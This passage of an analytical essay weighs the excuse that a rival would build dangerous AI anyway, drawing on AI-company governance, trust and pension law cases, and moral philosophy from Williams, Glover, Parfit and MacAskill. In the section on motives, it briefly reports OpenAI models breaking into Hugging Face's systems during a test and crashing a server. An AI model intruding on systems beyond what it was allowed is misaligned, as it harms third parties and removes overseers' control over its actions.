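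Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, disputes that a safer builder exists at all. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, he called the contest to build AI more capable than people a suicide race rather than an arms race. He argued that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control such a system, everyone loses no matter which company builds it first. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that the size of the risk depends heavily on how companies train, test and guard their models, that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

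In the terms of the invented case, Amodei thinks care can cut a lab's risk from 1% to 0.4% or much lower, while Tegmark thinks care would hardly reduce the risk from the most powerful systems. If Tegmark is right, moving work from a careless company to a careful one reduces risk very little, and the safer-builder claim fails even if all its premises about competition are true. Evidence about today's models cannot settle that disagreement, and a court would not usually have to, since a plaintiff injured by an existing model would be suing over a much more ordinary failure.

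The last objection is that outsiders cannot check the safer-builder claim. Amodei responds that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and he wants legislation to require this of other frontier developers. He also proposes legal limits on the pace of development. Evaluators inside Anthropic can test its claims about its own safeguards. But they cannot see how careful its rivals are or what they would do if Anthropic held back, and the safer-builder claim depends on both. Only evaluators or regulators with access to several companies could compare them.

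## How trust law treats the same excuses

A developer knows far more than outsiders do about its models and its reasons for releasing them. Trust law has long dealt with a similar imbalance. A trustee controls property for the benefit of people who often cannot see what he does with it, so the law requires loyalty from him as well as care. If frontier developers, or the bodies that govern them, owed the public the same duties as stewards, some of their excuses would fail sooner than they do in negligence.

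Treating AI companies as stewards is mainly a proposal. The directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company, and a stranger injured by its product has to sue in tort. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures that partly resemble stewardship.

### The duties that OpenAI and Anthropic already have

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. A non-profit foundation controls it. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Delaware Attorney General (2025) made it a condition that the foundation keep control, including the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) ties that control to a special class of stock that the foundation must keep.

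Under the most important condition, the company's directors must base safety and security decisions only on OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that this means directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests in these decisions. A director therefore cannot defend dropping a safeguard just by saying that the company would have lost sales. She could still argue that revenue serves the mission, because a company that falls behind has less influence over how the technology develops. OpenAI also has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety decisions.

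A committee of the foundation's board can require more safeguards or stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain, however, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In September 2026, Kolter was also still the only foundation director who did not sit on the company's board.

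Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its directors have a looser duty. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They may therefore give some weight to losing business. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July. The co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

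Members of the public have little power to enforce any of this. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over how directors balance competing interests. OpenAI's conditions have stronger backing because attorneys general supervise charities.

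### Trustees who did what others do

Trust law can be more lenient than negligence law toward someone who followed common practice. Isaac Gaunt, a trustee, hired a broker to buy municipal securities for the trust. The broker gave him a note recording the supposed purchase, took the money and never delivered the securities. Sir George Jessel said in the Court of Appeal that a trustee need only conduct the trust's business as an ordinary prudent man of business would conduct his own. In 1883 the House of Lords confirmed in *Speight v Gaunt* that Gaunt did not have to replace the money, because prudent investors ordinarily paid their brokers in this way.

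Four years later, the same court limited the rule in *Learoyd v Whiteley* (available on BAILII). Trustees had lent trust money on the security of a brickfield, and the loan went bad. Lord Watson accepted that a trustee need be no more diligent than an ordinary prudent person managing his own affairs. But a trustee may not make the speculative investments with trust money that such people often make with their own. The trustees had to make up the loss.

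A developer that hired a reputable outside firm to test its model, on the industry's usual terms, would be in much the same position as Gaunt, while one that accepted a risk of catastrophe because its rivals did would be closer to the trustees in *Learoyd*. *Speight* also relied on the habits of people who would lose their own money if they were careless, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on strangers.

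American pension law compares fiduciaries with their peers more directly. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' retirement plans. Its standard of prudence, quoted in Chambers' *Court Finds American Airlines Liable for Breach of Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, is the care that a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters" would use.

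A federal trial court in Texas applied this standard in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc.* A pilot sued over the airline's retirement plans. BlackRock, an investment company that then promoted environmental and social goals, managed some of the plans' assets. In January 2025, after a four-day trial, Judge Reed O'Connor held that the airline and its benefits committee had breached their duty of loyalty by letting those goals influence the plans. But he found no breach of the duty of prudence, because they had followed prevailing industry practice. Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026) quotes him calling the prudence analysis "inherently comparative". According to PLANSPONSOR's *American Airlines Failed to Protect Workers’ 401(k)s in ESG Case*, he acknowledged that wider trends among fiduciaries might have shaped that practice.

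The court thus accepted custom as a complete defense on care but as no defense on loyalty. The ruling on care gives custom more weight than *The T.J. Hooper* does, and it is questionable because ERISA refers to what a prudent person would do, not what most fiduciaries do. Cohen & Buckmann's *Disloyal, Not Imprudent*, by a lawyer who took part in drafting ERISA, rejects the split and argues that the drafters would have regarded the two duties as inseparable. The statute lists them separately, so a court can find a breach of only one, but it is harder to see how a fiduciary who chose investments for the wrong reasons could have chosen them prudently.

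### Profit that a fiduciary may not keep

Trust law departs furthest from negligence in its rule against unauthorised profit. Lawyers often trace the rule to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. Lord King found no fraud but ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over what he had earned from it. He admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease".

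The child would have got nothing if the trustee had stood aside, because the landlord would have let the market to someone else. Lord King did not regard that as a defence. The likely reason, according to Wilde (2025) in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*, is that trustees might not try hard to prevent a landlord from refusing to renew a trust's lease if they could then take the lease themselves. Later cases, above all *Boardman v Phipps* in the 1960s, established that a fiduciary must give up such a profit even if he acted in good faith, caused no loss, used his own money and left the beneficiaries better off. A court can let him keep part of the profit as payment for his work and skill.

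In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), three businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to change the law. They had held senior positions in a business that was helping a dead billionaire's family recover his assets. The business had started work before it had a contract with the family. The men fell out with the business, disparaged it to the family, resigned, and then used its confidential information to win the contract for themselves. The trial judge ordered them to pay $134 million, which was their net profit less 25% for their work and skill.

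They argued that the court should apply a but-for test, saying they would have won the same contract and made the same money lawfully if they had resigned before doing anything disloyal. Failing that, they wanted to keep half the profits, because the judge had found that without the breach the two sides would probably have agreed to an equal split.

All seven justices rejected the appeal, though for different reasons. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, held that as soon as the fiduciary makes the profit, it belongs to the person the fiduciary serves. Handing it over is a duty in itself and not compensation for a wrong, so it does not matter what would otherwise have happened. He thought a but-for test would weaken the deterrent, which depends on fiduciaries knowing that they cannot keep the money.

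Lord Leggatt disagreed with much of this. He regarded the payment as a remedy for misusing an opportunity that belonged to someone else, and he thought such a remedy always requires a causal link between the misuse and the profit. The link existed here because the men would have made none of the money without exploiting the business's opportunity and information. Lord Burrows also saw the payment as a remedy, but said that courts ordering it ignore the profit a defendant could have made lawfully. He thought principle and policy supported that approach. Lady Rose thought such a far-reaching change was a matter for Parliament, which had put company directors' duties into statute in 2006.

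Wilde criticises the majority for conflating two arguments. One is that the fiduciary could have made the profit lawfully, which courts had already rejected as a defence. The other is that he would have done so, an ordinary but-for argument that Wilde thinks the court dismissed without proper attention. He also finds the court's guidance on causation for future cases very vague. The criticism has some force, especially where a fiduciary has good evidence of what he would have done. But that evidence usually comes from the fiduciary himself, and a rule meant to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation would be less effective if they could escape it with a plausible claim that they would otherwise have acted honestly.

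### Loss that the breach must have caused

Trust law is much closer to negligence when the complaint is about a loss caused by carelessness. In the UK Supreme Court case *AIB Group (UK) Plc v Mark Redler & Company Solicitors* (2014), AIB lent £3.3 million to a couple remortgaging their home. Murrin (2014), in *AIB Group (UK) Ltd v Mark Redler & Co Solicitors [2014]*, recounts that the bank's solicitors had to pay off two earlier loans from Barclays but mistakenly paid off only one. Barclays therefore kept a claim on the house ahead of AIB's. The couple defaulted, and the house sold for far less than they owed.

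AIB argued that the solicitors had paid out its money in breach of trust and should restore nearly all of its loss. The court awarded it only about £275,000, the extra loss from the unpaid Barclays debt. As Stone and Padfield explain in *Breaching a 'commercial trust'*, AIB would have lost the rest even if the solicitors had followed their instructions. Lord Reed said that the larger claim, which CMS's *Solicitors' PI* puts at £2.4 million, would have made the solicitors pay for the "hopeless inadequacy" of the security that AIB had accepted before they were involved.

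The same argument, that the outcome would have been no different, therefore succeeded in *AIB* and failed in *Rukhadze*. Lord Briggs explained that compensation replaces what the victim lost, so a court has to work out what her position would have been without the breach, whereas an account of profits does not depend on her loss.

Some American courts make the fiduciary prove that his breach did not cause the loss. In *Brotherston v. Putnam Investments, LLC* (2018), available on Justia, two former employees of an investment company challenged the funds in its retirement plan. The First Circuit held that once employees show a breach and a loss, the fiduciary must prove that the resulting investments were objectively prudent anyway. Otherwise, the court said in a passage quoted by PLANADVISER, employees would have to name the investments a careful fiduciary might have chosen, "only to be told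 'guess again.'"

PLANSPONSOR's *Supreme Court Asks Solicitor General to Weigh In on Home Depot* counts three other federal appeals courts on the same side and two that leave the burden with the employees. In December 2025, the government urged the Supreme Court to hear *Pizarro v. Home Depot*, which could have settled the matter, according to Mayer Brown's *US Solicitor General Supports Plan Sponsors on Key ERISA Legal Questions* (2025). The employees withdrew their petition the next month, leaving the appeals courts divided. The U.S. Department of Labor welcomed the withdrawal and said that ERISA does not shift the burden, reversing its position under President Biden.

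Shifting the burden matters most when the evidence is poor. If experts agreed that Lab A's missing safeguard would have prevented only four harms in ten, Lab A could prove that leaving it out probably made no difference, and it would win under either rule. If nobody could produce a reliable figure, which is likely after a new kind of catastrophe, the injured person would lose in negligence unless a court relaxed the usual rule, whereas Lab A would lose under *Brotherston*.

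A plaintiff who proves a breach of loyalty must still prove a loss to win compensation. O'Connor awarded the American Airlines employees no money in September 2025 because they had not proved that the disloyalty caused any loss. Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025) reports that he instead issued a permanent injunction changing how the airline must run its plans.

### A developer that profits from the race

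Suppose Lab A were legally a steward for the public. It leaves out its safeguard and explains that Lab B was about to release a similar model. Leaving out the safeguard saves Lab A $300 million and lets it keep $1 billion in profit that would otherwise have gone to Lab B.

If Lab A did this to keep the money, its explanation would not help it keep the profit. Under Lord Briggs's approach, it could not defend itself by arguing that Lab B would have earned the $1 billion instead, that the public would have been in the same danger anyway, or that the public would have agreed if asked. It probably could not deduct what it would have earned lawfully by adding the safeguard and launching three months later. Unlike a negligence suit, this kind of claim doesn't require that anyone was hurt. But if somebody were hurt and sought compensation, Lab A could again argue, as the solicitors did in *AIB*,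 that she would have suffered the loss anyway.

The rule applies only to profit the fiduciary had no permission to make. OpenAI and Anthropic attract investors by promising them a return, which their charters allow, so their ordinary sales would not be a breach even if they had stricter duties to the public. The rule fits individuals better. A foundation director who voted to release a model because his own business would gain would be in a position much like the trustee's in *Keech*. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both of OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that either director has acted on it.

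### Which excuses concern loyalty

The competitive-cost claim is most clearly about loyalty, because the developer would bear the cost. A trustee cannot justify exposing beneficiaries to danger by saying that he would otherwise have lost income to another trustee. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it will not slow down alone. Those are legitimate business reasons for a company whose directors must balance several interests, but a steward who gave the first would be describing a conflict of interest.

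Custom and inevitability are relevant only to the duty of care. Other developers' practices don't show whose interests a particular developer was serving. Whether the harm would have happened anyway affects how much a careless fiduciary must pay, but a selfish decision is disloyal either way.

The safer-builder claim can raise a question of care or of loyalty. Estimating how much of the avoided risk would reappear at a rival takes skill, and a steward who honestly gets it wrong may be careless without being disloyal. In a judgment that Wilde quotes, Lord Justice Millett wrote that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" has not broken a fiduciary duty. Loyalty is at issue when the people making the estimate would profit from one answer. The usual solutions are to get the beneficiaries' informed consent, which the public has no practical way to give, or to let somebody disinterested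 decide. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, but they own stock and the trustees do not. It therefore matters that Anthropic's policy requires the trust to approve decisions that depend heavily on marginal risk.

Motives are often hard to prove. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's responders had already linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests. Not For Private Gain reports that the responders advised on June 27 that stopping the test "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7. If the staff misjudged the danger, they failed to take enough care. If directors pressed on to keep pace with a rival's launch, they broke the condition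 that only the mission may guide safety decisions. No public evidence shows which happened, or whether the foundation's safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs. In *Brotherston*, the employees lost their disloyalty claim partly because they couldn't point to any action that only a disloyal motive could explain, and a developer with both a mission and a business can nearly always offer an innocent explanation.

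### Whether a loyal steward should stay in the race

Developers can object that this reasoning misunderstands stewardship, because a steward has to consider the total risk to the people he serves, not just the risk from his own conduct. If the safer-builder claim is true, holding back would protect Lab A's reputation but expose the public to more risk.

Under *Keech*, the trustee could have taken the lease for the child if the landlord had been willing, but he could not take it for himself. A steward could likewise stay in the race if that lowered total risk, but it would have to leave its own profit out of the decision and stand aside for a rival who would do the job better. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its Charter, to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first and to start helping it. *Not For Private Gain* has asked the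 company to confirm that the promise still stands and to explain how it would carry it out.

Lab A would still have to estimate how much of the avoided risk would reappear at Lab B. A duty of loyalty would change who makes that estimate and what they stand to gain from it.

A stronger version of the objection is that building frontier models takes enormous amounts of capital, which investors would not supply to a company that had to surrender everything it earned. A strict rule against profit could therefore drive out the careful developers and leave the field to those with no duty to the public. This is a good reason not to apply *Keech* to a whole company. It is a much weaker objection to the condition OpenAI accepted in 2025, which lets the company earn money for its investors but forbids its directors to weigh that money against safety.

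## Whether being replaceable lessens moral responsibility

People use the inevitability claim to judge themselves as well as to defend lawsuits. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that May that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

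Philosophers have mostly examined this excuse through examples about weapons. They disagree about what is wrong with it, and some think it is occasionally right.

### George the chemist

The excuse depends on a short argument:

- An act is wrong because of a bad outcome only if the outcome would have been better without the act.
- If I refuse, somebody else will do the same thing and the outcome will be just as bad.
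- So if I do it, my act is not wrong because of that outcome.

The act could still be wrong for another reason, such as breaking a promise. But consequentialists think that only consequences matter, so they have no other kind of reason to offer. The best-known consequentialists are utilitarians, who judge consequences by how much happiness they contain.

The most famous test case comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. The strain of relying on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, and the older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses. He also knows that the job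 would then go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

George's refusal would therefore make the outcome worse, so the older chemist is making the safer-builder claim, with a substitution rate above 100%. Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should accept. He attributes this to "negative responsibility", the doctrine that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. The doctrine leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments central to his life. Williams says that expecting George to drop it whenever other people's plans change the calculation is an attack on his integrity, and he concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong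 for George.

Williams is less sure about Jim, a visitor to a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should do it. The captives are begging Jim to accept, and he can see the people he would save. In George's case, nobody whom the weapons might kill has asked him to take the job, and the benefit to them depends on a prediction about another man's career.

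### Glover on side effects

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover took the excuse more seriously than Williams did. His 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses a scientist offered weapons research and Britain's sale of arms to South Africa under apartheid. If the excuse works in those cases, it also seems to work for a hired killer or a police torturer, because someone else would take the job. Glover thought most people would reject it for the killer and the torturer, but that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

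A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover did not think this helped. The scientist can describe his act as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, nothing would change. If he must leave out the other applicants, the test omits facts that affect the outcome. For example, a country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did might be destroyed if no others disarmed.

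Glover preferred to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, which whoever takes the job instead would probably not have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

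These side effects would often justify refusing, but not always. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. George nearly fits that description. Williams had also considered side effects and thought they would not change the utilitarian's answer about George. He remarked that people accept very weak evidence for remote effects when those effects support the respectable conclusion.

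The arms sale is easier to criticise. Other governments notice when a major supplier stops selling, and some of them may follow. Glover called this kind of self-reinforcing effect a "spiral", as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A replacement supplier may also charge more or deliver later. A government that says its refusal would make no difference is predicting what several other governments will do, and that prediction suits its arms industry.

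### Acts that do harm together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, attacked the argument's first premise with an example. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. If the first premise is right, the man's death doesn't make either shooter's act wrong, which Parfit found absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

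This needs a limit, or the group could include everyone in the world. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not in the group because his behaviour was irrelevant.

Parfit's principle applies well to two arms dealers who each supply enough weapons for the same massacre. It is harder to apply to George, because if he takes the job, his rival never does that research, and the rival's willingness to do it is not an act that combines with George's to hurt anyone. The principle is therefore a better answer to the excuse of being replaceable when several sellers all sell than when a single seller would have been replaced.

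Parfit thought it is sometimes right to contribute to a death. In another case, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it, because the man is no worse off and another person lives. Y's excuse depends on a harm already under way and a definite benefit to someone else, whereas George's friend can only predict the harm and the benefit.

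Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. The two gunmen acted wrongly as a pair, but in one sense of "wrongly", neither did so individually. He now explained each man's guilt by what that man had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. Even without an agreement, a person should hold back if nothing would be lost by it and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same.

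### Small chances and small contributions

Parfit's last point is an objection to the second premise, since "somebody else will do it" is seldom certain. Even a small chance of preventing a great harm can matter a lot. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a nuclear engineer who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is one, and a reactor has many parts that could each carry such a risk every day.

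Shelly Kagan (2011) applies similar reasoning to consumers. Suppose a farm raises chickens in batches of 100, and one purchase in every hundred leads it to raise another batch. A shopper who doesn't know where she is in the sequence has a 1% chance of causing 100 more chickens to suffer. On average, her purchase causes one more chicken to suffer, the same as if the farm raised each bird to order.

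George can use the same method. Suppose his research would do ten units of harm and his rival's would do twelve. If *q* is the chance that nobody fills the post when George refuses, the expected harm after a refusal is 12 × (1 − *q*), so refusing does less expected harm when *q* is more than one sixth. If the rival would do no more harm than George, any chance of an empty post would be a reason to refuse.

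Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this approach often overestimates the expected effect of one person's choice because supply chains contain slack. If shops absorb small changes in demand by throwing away unsold meat, the chance that one purchase leads to another batch might be one in a million. The expected effect would then be a ten-thousandth of a chicken. Norcross, who had made an argument like Kagan's, replies that such objections fail, and that even significantly different figures would not justify buying the meat.

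For jobs, the slack is the supply of other applicants. A laboratory with fifty good candidates loses little when one refuses, but a laboratory that needs a rare skill may be delayed by a year. The expected-difference argument is therefore strongest for the most talented people. Employers would also most like to persuade these people that they are replaceable.

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises a different objection, that expected-value reasoning about one person's emissions leads either to no duty at all or to an implausibly demanding one. If a car journey has almost no expected effect, people may drive as they like. But if its expected harm is large enough to forbid a pleasure trip, the same reasoning would forbid many other ordinary activities.

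A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog raises cases in which arguably no single act triggers any harm. In Parfit's version, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Nobody can feel the difference one press makes, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit answered that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice.

Glover had made a similar point with an example in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit used to steal one villager's plate of a hundred beans. Now each takes one bean from every plate and claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch.

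That is an answer to people who say their contribution is too small to count, but not to people who say they are replaceable. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans, but they keep none if a substitute takes his place in the raid.

### A duty to the people at risk

Another reply rejects the first premise. On this view, George has a duty not to help endanger people, whatever his rival would do. The people at risk have a claim against anyone who endangers them, and one person's willingness to violate that claim doesn't excuse another person who violates it. Otherwise two people who were both willing to do the work could each cite the other as an excuse. Justice Owen refused to allow a similar result in the case of the two fires.

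A duty owed to potential victims is a better basis for criticising George's acceptance of the job than Williams's appeal to integrity, because it also applies to a chemist who never cared about weapons. Integrity concerns George's own commitments, so it gives such a chemist no reason to refuse.

Glover objects that other people may be harmed when someone keeps his conscience clean. He discusses a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which says that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but "not through me." Someone who follows that principle when it makes the outcome worse may be giving too much weight to his own purity. Glover compares him to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners try to hold on to the onion, she kicks them away, saying that it is hers,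 and the onion breaks.

Glover also doubted that anyone could draw up a workable list of absolute prohibitions, but the duty need not be absolute. It could give way when breaking it would clearly make the people at risk safer, as it would for Jim's captives. On this version, the inevitability claim doesn't excuse George. If the outcome would be the same either way, he has no benefit to weigh against his duty and should refuse. The safer-builder claim may justify accepting the job if doing so would substantially reduce the danger, but George needs good evidence that it would, because his need for the salary could bias his judgment.

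### MacAskill's defence of replaceability

William MacAskill (2013) gives the fullest defence of this kind of reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He starts with good deeds. If Sophie works for a charity and saves ten lives a week, but the next applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. She might do far more good by earning $150,000 a year elsewhere and giving away $100,000 of it, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated very little.

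MacAskill then extends the argument to careers many people consider wrong. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would have taken the job, so her decision probably adds nothing to carbon emissions, and because she cares about the climate, she may find ways to reduce them. Her donations also help poor people. If nobody is worse off and some people are better off, the supposed victims would want her to take the job. He compares her to Jim.

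In other careers, such as speculating in wheat, a worker may harm different people from those her replacement would have harmed. MacAskill thinks her work can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and she either does less harm than her replacement would have done or achieves a much greater good. He accepts that causing harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit, so saving slightly more people than she harms would not justify her work.

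His best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. People admire Schindler, and anyone who thinks it is always wrong to do a harmful job that somebody else would have done has to explain why.

Schindler is a demanding precedent, however, because he harmed his employers' cause on purpose and people admire him for those he rescued. He would have had no such defence if he had run the factories well and kept the money. MacAskill does not treat replaceability as a general excuse. He excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing and guarding a concentration camp, even though someone else would take those jobs too. He also ranks careers by how much good they do for others, without saying that anyone is obliged to choose the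 best one. He grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, and replies that many people have no deep commitment against the careers open to them, or have one that rests on a mistake. This answers the appeal to integrity but leaves open whether George owes something to the weapons' victims.

Replaceability can also be harder to calculate than it looks. *Which ethical careers make a difference* (Todd, 2012) points out that replacements come in chains. The person who takes Sophie's job leaves a job that somebody else fills, and so on. This could considerably weaken the case for George taking the post. If he does, his zealous rival will still need work and may find it in another weapons laboratory. George would then have added his own research to the total without keeping his rival out of weapons work.

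A different criticism, made in a post on a University of Oxford blog, is that the harm people do while earning money can exceed the good they do by giving it away. The post quotes a writer who claims more than three decades' experience on Wall Street. When asked how much the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate to undo the damage, he said more than they had ever made.

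### Wrongness, blame and compensation

A sound argument that an act was not wrong would still not settle how much blame the person deserves or whether he owes anything to those he hurt.

Parfit's 1988 draft distinguishes whether an act is right given all the facts from whether it is right given what the person has reason to believe. Suppose floodwater threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine in either case. People should close the third gate, even though one of the other two would certainly save all ten. Whether someone is replaceable is usually uncertain too. A chemist has to decide using the evidence he has about his rivals, and he can't justify his decision with facts that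 nobody could have known when he made it.

Blame depends more on the person's beliefs and motives than on the outcome. Parfit rejected the view that a successful murderer deserves more punishment than one whose victim survives by luck. By the same reasoning, a man who takes a weapons job for the money, without caring whether anyone else would take it, should not be blamed less because someone else would have, since that was not one of his reasons. Glover warned against the opposite mistake of treating an act as right because we admire the person who did it. George might be wrong to refuse and still deserve respect for the feelings behind his refusal.

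Hinton probably has a better defence than his excuse that someone else would have done the work. When he began his research in the 1970s, neural networks could do very little, and he had little reason to expect dangerous systems within his lifetime. That reduces his blame even if nobody could have replaced him. The excuse may also be less convincing for him than for most people in AI, because few researchers believed in neural networks for much of his career, and the field might have developed more slowly without him.

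Compensation is a further issue because somebody must bear the loss. The law already stops each gunman in Parfit's example from avoiding payment by pointing to the other. The excuse would have an even stranger result if the other person never acted and would only have been a replacement. The rival who never took the job has hurt nobody and owes nothing, so if George's replaceability excused him too, an injured person would have no one to claim from, even though one identifiable man did the work. A person can also owe compensation without deserving much blame, as when a careful driver damages a neighbour's fence and pays for the repair.

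### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that refusing would be pointless. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money to let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed. Participants first saw a picture of a mouse and a video of the killing, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% agreed to the killing for €10 or less.

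Others traded in markets, where a buyer and a seller could split €20 if they agreed on a price and let the seller's mouse die. About 72% of the 18 sellers who each bargained with one buyer were willing to trade for €10 or less, as were about 76% of the 54 sellers in markets with nine sellers and seven buyers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

This experiment is weaker evidence about replaceability than people often assume. A seller with a single buyer could always save the mouse by refusing to trade, so sellers could not use being replaceable as an excuse in the setting that produced most of the increase. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir also found a different cause, which was that the people deciding alone had chosen once while the traders had played repeatedly. They reproduced the original result, but the difference disappeared when both groups repeated their decisions.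 Breyer and Weimann (2013) went further in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* and argued that the original data should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) later tested the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. People in groups of eight decided at the same time, and if even one of them chose the money, all eight mice died. A significantly higher share of people chose to kill than when each decided the fate of one mouse alone. An earlier version of the study, Falk and Szech's *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, reported that the less people thought their own choice would matter, the more likely they were to kill.

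Those people may have been reasoning correctly. If each of the other seven has a 46% chance of choosing to kill, as in the first experiment, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. One person's refusal would save eight mice 1.3% of the time, an average of about a tenth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. If everyone reasons this way and each person's chance of choosing to kill rises to 60%, a refusal saves the mice only 0.16% of the time. This is one of Glover's spirals, and the group will almost certainly kill all eight mice, even though each person can truthfully say that refusing would probably have saved none of them.

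Social norms may limit how far people use their replaceability as an excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments on whether people act selfishly more often when someone else would do so in their place. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people did not use this excuse if a social norm classified the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly if there was no such norm. The published version says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. According to the conference abstract *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, however, Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 that the excuse explained a complete erosion of moral standards and compliance with norms in markets where people could trade several units.

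These experiments measure how often people act as if the excuse were valid, which cannot settle whether it is. People may act that way because they have reasoned well or because they want the money. The experimenters also fix by rule what will happen if somebody refuses, but outside the laboratory that is usually in dispute. A consequentialist and a believer in strict duties could accept every result and still disagree about whether the participants acted wrongly.

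The work on norms is more useful for judging the second premise. "Somebody else will do it" is a prediction about other people, and it is less likely to come true if their profession considers the work shameful. The older chemist could tell George about a keen rival only because at least one young chemist saw nothing wrong with the job.
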